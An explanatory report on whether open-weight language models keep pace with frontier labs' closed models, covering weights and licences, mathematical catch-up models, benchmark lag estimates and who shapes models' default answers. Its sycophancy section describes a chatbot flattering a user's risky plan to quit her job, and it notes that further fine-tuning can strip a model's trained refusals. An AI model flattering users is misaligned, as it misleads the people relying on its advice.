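# Whether AI capability stays with frontier labs or spreads to open-weight models, and who gains influence over users

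## Open weights, frontier labs and influence over users

Large language models are programs that have learned to write from very large collections of text. They power the chatbots that people ask for advice and the software agents that companies use to work on code. The few companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their best models are closed, which means that users access them through the developer's service or a licensed host and never get a copy. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

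The length of that delay affects how many organisations can offer AI close to the best. Whose models people use and who shapes the answers they get are separate matters that more directly affect what people believe.

### What weights are and what a download permits

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers and loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, until they capture patterns in the data. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a copy of the model.

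People who download weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, study it, change it and pass it on. A clinic can run the model on its own servers and keep patients' notes there. A small company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. Further training can also undo a model's refusals to help with crimes, because those refusals were themselves trained in by adjusting the weights.

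Hardware limits how much users gain from open weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes its largest as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion weights, which is far too large for a laptop. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Users without enough hardware can instead pay a company that hosts the weights and send it requests, much as they would with a closed model. Customers can sometimes modify closed models too. OpenAI, for example, has let them fine-tune GPT-5 on its own servers without giving them the weights.

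Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the label "open source", which many people apply to any downloadable model, often overstates how much the developer has disclosed. Open source in the full sense would include the training data and training code, so that outsiders could rebuild the model from scratch. Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, classifies Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight in the lecture *Open Language Models*, and research projects such as OLMo and Pythia as open source. Nvidia's Nemotron, which comes with a good part of its data, falls somewhere between. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Outsiders can test how an open-weight model answers a political question and inspect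 its weights, but without the data they have little hope of tracing a slant back to the texts that produced it.

Weights also come with licences. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's open models have standard permissive licences that let anyone use, modify and sell them. Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires a company running the model for paying customers to make a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this, and a licence does not stop anyone prepared to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in their licence.

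### How developers train a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run an enormous body of text, and often images and audio, through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to a user. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

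Post-training comes next and helps determine both what the model can do and how it behaves. In some of it, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

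Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how much post-training can add. It is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Effective compute measures hardware and know-how together by multiplying the computation used in training by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, but one has methods that reach a given result with a quarter of the computation. That developer's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, and the other would need four times as many chips, or four times as long, to match it. Moonshot claimed a similar gain for Kimi K3, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes as "2.5 times more intelligence per unit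 of compute". Any such figure depends heavily on how one measures intelligence.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the worked reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. According to Bengio and colleagues, that fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting pre-training. A closed model can also serve as a teacher, because the student's developer needs its outputs and not its weights.

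### The leaders in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares releases over time on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. The score gap between the best closed and best open-weight models was therefore 31 points. The lag was 64 days, measured from when an earlier Claude model reached Kimi's score to when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Both figures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

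The ranking of the closed models depends on the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on Epoch AI's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models in eleven fields, from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering, and they found Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but still overrated.

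Kimi's lead over Ergo is also uneven. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on eight of nine public benchmarks, and Ergo scores higher on all three of Amazon's internal ones. Amazon argues that its internal tasks are more objective because it kept their data out of training. That is a fair point about contamination, but Amazon also chose the tasks. Moonshot and Amazon are both second-tier developers, meaning that their best models trail the frontier labs' best, and developers in this tier can be closed as well as open.

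### Open releases since 2023

| Weights published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) |

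DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well on a number of benchmarks as o1, OpenAI's closed model for step-by-step reasoning. Since its release, Chinese developers have supplied most of the notable open weights. Of the nine releases after R1 in Lambert's chronology, which runs to August 2026, only gpt-oss came from outside China. It was OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019.

Moonshot sells access first and publishes the weights later. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The weights were due on 27 July on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post them. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was already using that model through Moonshot's service on 23 October, and the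 weights followed twelve days later, on 4 November.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user on its own servers. It loses that power if it publishes the weights. Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep running it or post it somewhere else. The developer can publish a better version but can't make people install it. Companies that have built the old version into their products also inherit its flaws. Some users will add new flaws. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

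Developers therefore have to build in safeguards before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights. This may be better than training a model to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

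Faults unrelated to hacking are also harder to fix once a model has been downloaded. If a developer finds that its chatbot praises bad ideas, it can change a closed model in a single update, but downloaded copies will keep the fault until each operator replaces them. This permanence also protects users. A company that dislikes a new version can keep the old one, and no developer can quietly change the answers of a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

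### Sycophancy and epistemic influence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. Suppose a woman with four months of savings excitedly tells a chatbot that she is thinking of quitting her job to open a café. The chatbot praises her courage and calls the plan solid. If the facts do not support that reply, it is sycophantic. One way to detect sycophancy is to change only the tone of the question. If a second user with the same savings and plan writes gloomily, and the chatbot agrees that quitting would be reckless, then its advice depends on the user's mood.

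Epistemic influence is the effect a chatbot has on what users believe, how sure they are and what they consider. The woman might come to think that cafés usually succeed, or she might keep the same opinion but become more confident in it. She might also never think of asking her employer for part-time hours because it never came up in the conversation, and a survey of only her beliefs would not detect this.

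A sycophantic reply has no influence if the user recognises the flattery and discounts it, while a blunt and accurate reply about her savings might change her mind completely. Influence is therefore not harmful in itself, and some standard has to separate acceptable influence from the rest. The closest one in Bengio and colleagues is their definition of human autonomy, which people have when they can arrive at their own views and aims, and live by them, "free from undue external influence". It is hard to decide what counts as "undue". Most people would apply the word to advice that a company had tilted to keep them chatting, but few would apply it to a correct fact about rent.

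Much also depends on a model's default behaviour, which is what it does unless the user changes it. The woman could have asked for the strongest case against her plan. If she didn't, she got the default that the developer or the company running the app had chosen for all users.

### Capability, audience and control

People arguing about concentration in AI often conflate being able to build a capable model, having an audience, and controlling what the model says.

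Few organizations can build very capable models, even when anyone can download the weights for free. A firm that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a very capable model that it can fine-tune, but it doesn't get Moonshot's training data or engineers, or the computing power to train the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the firm could keep using the model it had but would gradually fall behind.

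Convenience and distribution affect which models people use as much as capability does. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download Ergo and run it themselves or use it through Bedrock, Amazon's own hosting service. An open-weight model can thus bring its developer more customers without weakening its influence over them. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. This figure needs care because OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

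A developer first shapes what a model says by choosing its data and post-training. A host or app maker can then add standing instructions or fine-tune the model, and a government can set rules for all of them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which deal largely with content control, apply to open and closed models alike. If a thousand companies each ran an unmodified copy of Kimi for their own customers, no one company would have the whole audience, but a single developer would have chosen the default answer that all those customers get when they ask about quitting a job. If one hugely popular app instead let its users choose among ten developers' models, the audience would be in one place, but the answers would still vary for as long as the app's owner allowed the choice.

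## Mathematical models of whether followers catch up

A model's default answers are first set by a developer that could afford to train it. The number of developers near the top depends on whether those with less money can keep up with the frontier labs, and researchers have written several simple mathematical models of this. In most of them, a leader keeps raising its spending while a follower spends far less. Whether the follower catches up depends heavily on how one measures the gap between them.

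### A follower on a fixed budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT, argues that developers with small, fixed budgets will end up with models that perform nearly as well as those of the richest developers. Thompson's slide presentation of the same title starts with two developers who each spend $1,000 on training. The "meek" one spends $1,000 again every year, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 each year, which Thompson gives as the historical rate. Both can rent the latest chips and use the latest training methods. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year (1.4 × 2.8), while the other's grows about fourteenfold (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6).

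The argument measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after pre-training. Lower is better. In many experiments loss has fallen as a power law in effective compute C:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and α is a small positive exponent. If both developers start with effective compute C₀, and it grows by a factor of a each year for the follower and b for the leader, the floor cancels out and the difference in loss after t years is:

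loss gap = A·(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A·(bᵗC₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first. The leader soon has little loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. Eventually the follower improves more each year than the leader, and the gap starts to close.

In an illustrative example, the follower's effective compute grows 4× a year, the leader's grows 14× a year, and the scaling exponent is 0.15. With that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times as much effective compute, close to the 90-fold figure that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives for a well-known set of scaling laws. As a fraction of the starting loss above the floor, the gap in loss between leader and follower is 0.14 after one year. It peaks at about 0.23 after nearly three and a half years. After ten years it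 is 0.11, smaller than after the first year, even though the leader then has about 276,000 times the follower's effective compute.

How much this should reassure a follower depends on what loss captures. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking loss is key to understanding progress in AI. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give the loss gap between two models a practical meaning by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to see to decide which model predicts better. That amount is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap doubles the text needed.

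They also concede that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict arithmetic well, but so little ordinary text involves arithmetic that learning them barely lowers the overall loss. And as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A leader could pull ahead at that stage without widening the gap in pre-training loss.

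### The gap can shrink while the lag grows

In the worked example, the score gap on a given day and the time lag move in opposite directions, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

After t years the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of 4ᵗ. The leader reached that point earlier, at the time s for which 14ˢ = 4ᵗ. Taking logarithms gives s = t·(ln 4/ln 14), so the lag is:

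lag = t − s = t·(1 − ln 4/ln 14) ≈ 0.47t

| Years since equal start | Loss gap (starting loss = 1) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 57 |

The lag grows by almost six months every year. The follower still does well on loss because the leader's most recent years of work have reduced it so little. Being nearly five years behind in year ten leaves a smaller gap in loss than being six months behind in year one.

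Neither the exponent α nor loss appears in the formula for the lag. Any measure that depends only on effective compute gives the same lag, because the lag measures when each developer passed a given point, not how much that point was worth. The lag also shows only how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. In year five that is 28 months, but the follower will need another 54 months to reach the level the leader has by then, because the leader is advancing almost twice as fast.

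The leading open-weight developers do not seem to be fixed-budget followers. If the best of them had been on fixed budgets since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the formula would put them about 21 months behind by now, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is an average of four months. For the lag to hold steady in this model, the follower's effective compute has to grow as fast as the leader's. With 14-fold growth, a follower that stays four months behind always has about 41% of the leader's effective compute.

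A follower can also maintain a steady lag by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long a country could pause AI development before a rival caught up. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and also absorbs a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, as methods leak or spread. Suppose the leader advances one unit a month, while the follower advances half a unit by itself and absorbs a tenth of the gap. When the gap is two units, the follower gains only 0.7 units a month, so it falls further behind until the gap reaches five units and it gains a full unit a month. It then stays five months behind indefinitely while doing half as much research as the leader.

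A follower like this would have trouble overtaking. If the leader in the example stopped advancing, the follower would need about seven months to catch up, rather than five, because it would have less to borrow as the gap closed. In Gan's own calibration, a follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan assumed both the lag and the catch-up time, so the 81% is not evidence of how much any real developer borrows. We can't tell from a steady lag alone whether followers are spending heavily or copying well.

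### Which measures converge

The convergence result depends on loss having a floor. Fogelson and Brown, working with the three researchers who made the original argument, considered other measures of performance, including any that changes smoothly with effective compute and never gets worse as compute increases. They call such a measure "meek" if the difference between leader and follower goes to zero in the long run, whatever their two rates of exponential growth, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

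Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers' effective compute grows without limit and so both scores keep rising towards the same ceiling. The leader gets close to it sooner but can't exceed it, so the gap between them eventually shrinks towards zero.

The gap between leader and follower can also shrink toward zero on a measure without a ceiling, if the measure grows slowly enough. Specifically, the measure divided by log log C must go to zero as effective compute C increases. The theorem also requires that the measure's rate of change with respect to log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The double logarithm appears because effective compute grows exponentially. After t years in the worked example, the logarithm of effective compute has risen by t·ln 4 for the follower and t·ln 14 for the leader, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at about 1.9. Taking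 the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.64. A measure that grows like log log C therefore leaves the follower a fixed distance behind forever. On a slower-growing measure the gap shrinks toward zero, and on a faster-growing one, such as log C, it keeps widening.

Very few quantities grow more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when C goes from 10¹³ to 10²⁶ operations. Most of the measures Fogelson and colleagues found in the literature either have a ceiling or grow much faster than log log C, so the main question in practice is whether a measure has a ceiling.

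That sounds like a fact about the technology, but often the person measuring decides it. Consider a task made up of many steps, each of which the model must get right. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the longest task that the model can finish with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps. The following numbers are invented:

| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: error per step | 1% | 2% | |
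| Success on a ten-step task | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Later: error per step | 0.1% | 0.4% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |

The two measures differ only in the question they answer. Someone who checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be right will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project will notice more and more. Fogelson and colleagues plotted both measures from one stylised trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete. The leader's advantage in task length grew throughout, but its advantage on tasks of four minutes, an hour and four hours rose and then fell.

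Games also have both an unbounded measure of performance and a bounded one. In the Bradley–Terry system, each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Strength has no upper limit, and in games such as Hex and Connect Four it has grown as a power of training compute, but the chance of beating any given opponent can't exceed 100%. Chess engines may go on improving for a very long time, but a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a better engine.

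The percentage scores that developers publish with their models also have a ceiling, so they will eventually converge even if the underlying abilities do not. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale for comparing models over time. According to Fogelson and colleagues, that scale rises in line with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its own capability index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At a constant rate, the score gap is proportional to the lag, so a four-month lag always equals a little under five points. The gap and the lag therefore can't diverge on such an index, as they do in the worked example, unless the frontier stops rising linearly.

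The same reasoning applies to the computation a model uses to answer a question. Two companies may run the same downloaded weights, but one can afford a thousand attempts at each problem and the other only ten. The share of problems solved at least once can't exceed 100%, so the richer company's advantage on that measure eventually fades as computation gets cheaper. The advantage may persist if reliability is measured in "nines", where going from 99% to 99.9% counts as a full step.

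For some abilities, nobody yet knows which kind of measure is right. Fogelson and colleagues give persuasion as an example, and only experiments can settle whether it has a ceiling.

### Efficiency gains help leaders and followers at once

Pilz, Heim and Brown reached part of this result earlier, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), without assuming any formula for loss. They treat performance as a function of the money a developer invests in computation. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let a given budget buy better performance, which they call the performance effect.

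In their example, after a first round of efficiency gains, only the biggest investor can train a model with ability X. After the second round, a company with a moderate budget can too. After the third, an individual can afford it, but the company and the biggest investor by then have models with abilities well beyond X. Powerful AI can therefore become available to almost everyone without the leaders losing their lead. Whether this looks like diffusion or concentration depends on whether one tracks what hobbyists can do or who gets each new ability first.

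Pilz and colleagues also describe how smaller developers close in when performance reaches a ceiling, because the access effect continues while the leader gains little more from the performance effect. The ceiling can be technical, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. It can also come from the use, as with a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words.

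They expected rising investment to widen the leaders' advantage, at least in the near future. Fogelson and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear on bounded measures. Both can be right, since a gap that eventually closes may widen for years first. The convergence theorems don't show when the gap will close, and a policy maker or a company will usually care more about the next five years than about the long-run limit.

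### Sharing, secrecy and spending

In the original argument, better algorithms give both developers the same 2.8-fold gain each year. Estimates of that gain vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least training computation any model used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate also covers post-training, so it could include gains from imitating stronger models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and public data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, which together come to about a 1.9-fold gain each year.

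Putting these figures into the formula for the lag, with Thompson's values for the other two growth rates, gives a lag that grows by nearly seven months a year at 1.9-fold annual progress, three and a half months at 16-fold, and just under three months at 60-fold. Faster shared progress helps the follower, but no rate in this range keeps the lag steady on a fixed budget. This makes it harder to explain the record of open-weight developers by algorithmic progress alone.

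Algorithmic progress may also help large training runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new methods work only for developers with enough computation to use them. A developer whose computation stayed constant would then stop improving. A follower on a fixed budget would still benefit from cheaper chips, but its effective compute would grow about twofold a year instead of fourfold. In the worked example, this slower growth doubles the peak gap in loss, to 0.46, and leaves it at 0.33 after ten years instead of 0.11. More hopefully, the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they were working on large runs, and that they might get better at small ones if computation became scarce.

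Secrecy would hurt the follower in a similar way, since an unpublished method raises b without raising a. Labs do try to keep their methods secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found up to 61-fold differences between developers in the computation needed for a given capability. Fogelson and colleagues reply that followers still converge on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. Strictly, cheaper chips alone would be enough. But this defence establishes little, because a follower can be certain to converge and still be far behind for decades.

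The growth rate of the leader's spending also matters. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies can sustain this growth only while revenue justifies the spending. Fogelson and colleagues show that replacing exponential growth with growth as a power of time would delay convergence but would not change which measures converge.

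If the leader in the worked example suddenly freezes its budget after five years, both developers' effective compute then grows fourfold a year. The loss gap falls quickly, but the lag keeps rising from 28 months to 54 before it levels off, because the follower still has to work through all the levels that the leader passed when its compute was growing faster. The follower might also lose some of its free improvement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models spending on computation as a source of algorithmic progress, in which case a slowdown in the leader's spending would slow everyone's progress.

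Recent data raise doubts that any of these rates is constant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under steady growth and a fixed power law, loss should fall more and more slowly. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the drop a one-off. If the faster decline lasts, the leader's growth rate in the worked example is too low and the gap will peak higher than 0.23.

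*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlights Anthropic's surprising disclosure that most Claude models released this year were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, although a reply notes that the largest may have used more. If the leaders' advantage depends less on raw computation, the forecast for followers depends more on whether methods spread.

### When only first place pays

The analysis so far assumes that a slightly worse model is worth slightly less, but sometimes it is worth nothing. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins whether its margin is twenty points or a hundredth of a point. All the money can therefore keep going to one model even as another nearly matches its score. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't handle such rewards, because each developer's payoff depends on the others' performance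 as well as its own.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this happens. Suppose an opponent has strength 1, a follower 99 and a leader 999. The follower beats the opponent 99% of the time and the leader does so 99.9% of the time, so a customer who only needs to beat that opponent has little reason to pay for the better model. But the leader beats the follower 91% of the time. Pilz and colleagues expect such head-to-head contests in financial trading, where a marginal speed advantage can be decisive, in court, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument, and in entertainment, where competitors divide a fixed pool of attention. Chatbot companies competing for people's free time may be in the same position.

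Leaders can also keep their customers after losing their lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale. In these cases, users first came for the better model but now stay for other reasons, so convergence in capability would do little to spread them across providers.

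Competition can help followers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that divide their investment among abilities such as coding and creative writing to win more head-to-head comparisons. If returns diminish, a developer that trails in some ability can improve it more cheaply than the leader can, and has a reason to do so. The gaps then close, unless a developer that is far behind also gets little improvement per dollar, which may well be true of a small company without enough chips.

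Their data come from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage in Elo rating fell by 53% over the tenth-ranked model and by 66% over the fiftieth. Elo is a logarithmic version of Bradley–Terry strength and has no built-in ceiling. In the games mentioned above, it rose in line with the logarithm of training compute, so we would expect followers with fixed budgets to fall further behind. The gaps shrank instead, so either the followers on LM Arena are not on fixed budgets, or voters have reached the limit of the differences they can notice in a chat.

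Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused the gaps to narrow. They assume that developers care about their share of wins rather than their rank, so a model that is never the best can still benefit from beating weaker ones. This assumption is reasonable for a market in which people's tastes differ and their judgements are noisy, since the second-best model will then win a good share of comparisons, but it fits poorly when developers compete for a contract that only one can win.

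## Benchmark measurements of the lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing both on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests researchers use, when they start counting the lag, and how clearly one model must beat another to count as better.

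### Counting back from a release

Raschka calculated Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days by counting back from the release of the weights to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi's level, on 1 September 2026. By the same method, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

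By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed, but 29 days had passed without anyone publishing better weights. Ergo, then two days old, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then suddenly drops. Release-day figures therefore measure the lag at its lowest points.

The lag on a release day can be much shorter than the average lag. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July and K3.1 Pro's about 100 days later. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released only faster, cheaper "Flash" models in the meantime. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 on Raschka's index, the lag rose from 95 days to about 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average from late July to 3 December would then be about 130 days, twice the lag on K3.1 Pro's release day.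 A company choosing weights to download in an ordinary week faces a lag closer to that average.

The result also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot was 52 days behind Anthropic if we count from K3.1 Pro's October launch on Moonshot's own service, which Franzen (2026) covered in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model until the weights came out, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it as proprietary. The 52-day figure is the better guide to how fast Moonshot's engineers caught up, and the 64-day figure is the better guide to when everyone else could have a copy.

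Raschka's scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as a statistical estimate of general capability across all the company's tests. Its better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over long periods because the tests it includes change. Version 4.3.2 combined ten tests, while version 5.0 has nine, in four equally weighted categories.

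### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Few benchmarks stay useful for long. Today's models get nearly full marks on tests from 2023, and many current tests are so hard that 2023 models would score close to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by placing models and tests on one scale, using the method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out.

The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the simplest version of the formula:

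p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is two units higher, and 12% of the time when it is two units lower.

Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test. A newer model gets 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one. A third model takes only the hard test and gets 88%. The newer model is then two units above the old one, and the third is two units above the newer one, so the third must be four units above the old one even though those two never took the same test. With dozens of tests and hundreds of models, a computer estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores.

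Epoch AI first puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts what guessing would earn. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 25% becomes 0 and a score of 70% becomes 0.6. Many of the scores come from outside leaderboards, and those for some older tests come from the developers.

The index's points have no natural unit. Epoch AI explains that only differences between models are meaningful, and that a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model eight points ahead has a time horizon about three times as long.

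An index like the Intelligence Index compresses many abilities into one number, which can hide large differences between them. In a breakdown by Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, but its category scores range from 13 in science to about 41 in knowledge work. Two models with equal totals can be years apart on a task that a particular user cares about.

### From three months to four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was seven points. In late 2024, before the index existed, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about a year.

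The lag has varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. The two estimates differ partly because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant.

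Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This gave the four-month average lag for 2026 and an average score gap of eight points (90% interval 7 to 11).

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Four months is well inside the first study's interval, and the two studies averaged the distance between the curves differently, the first across levels of capability and the second across days.

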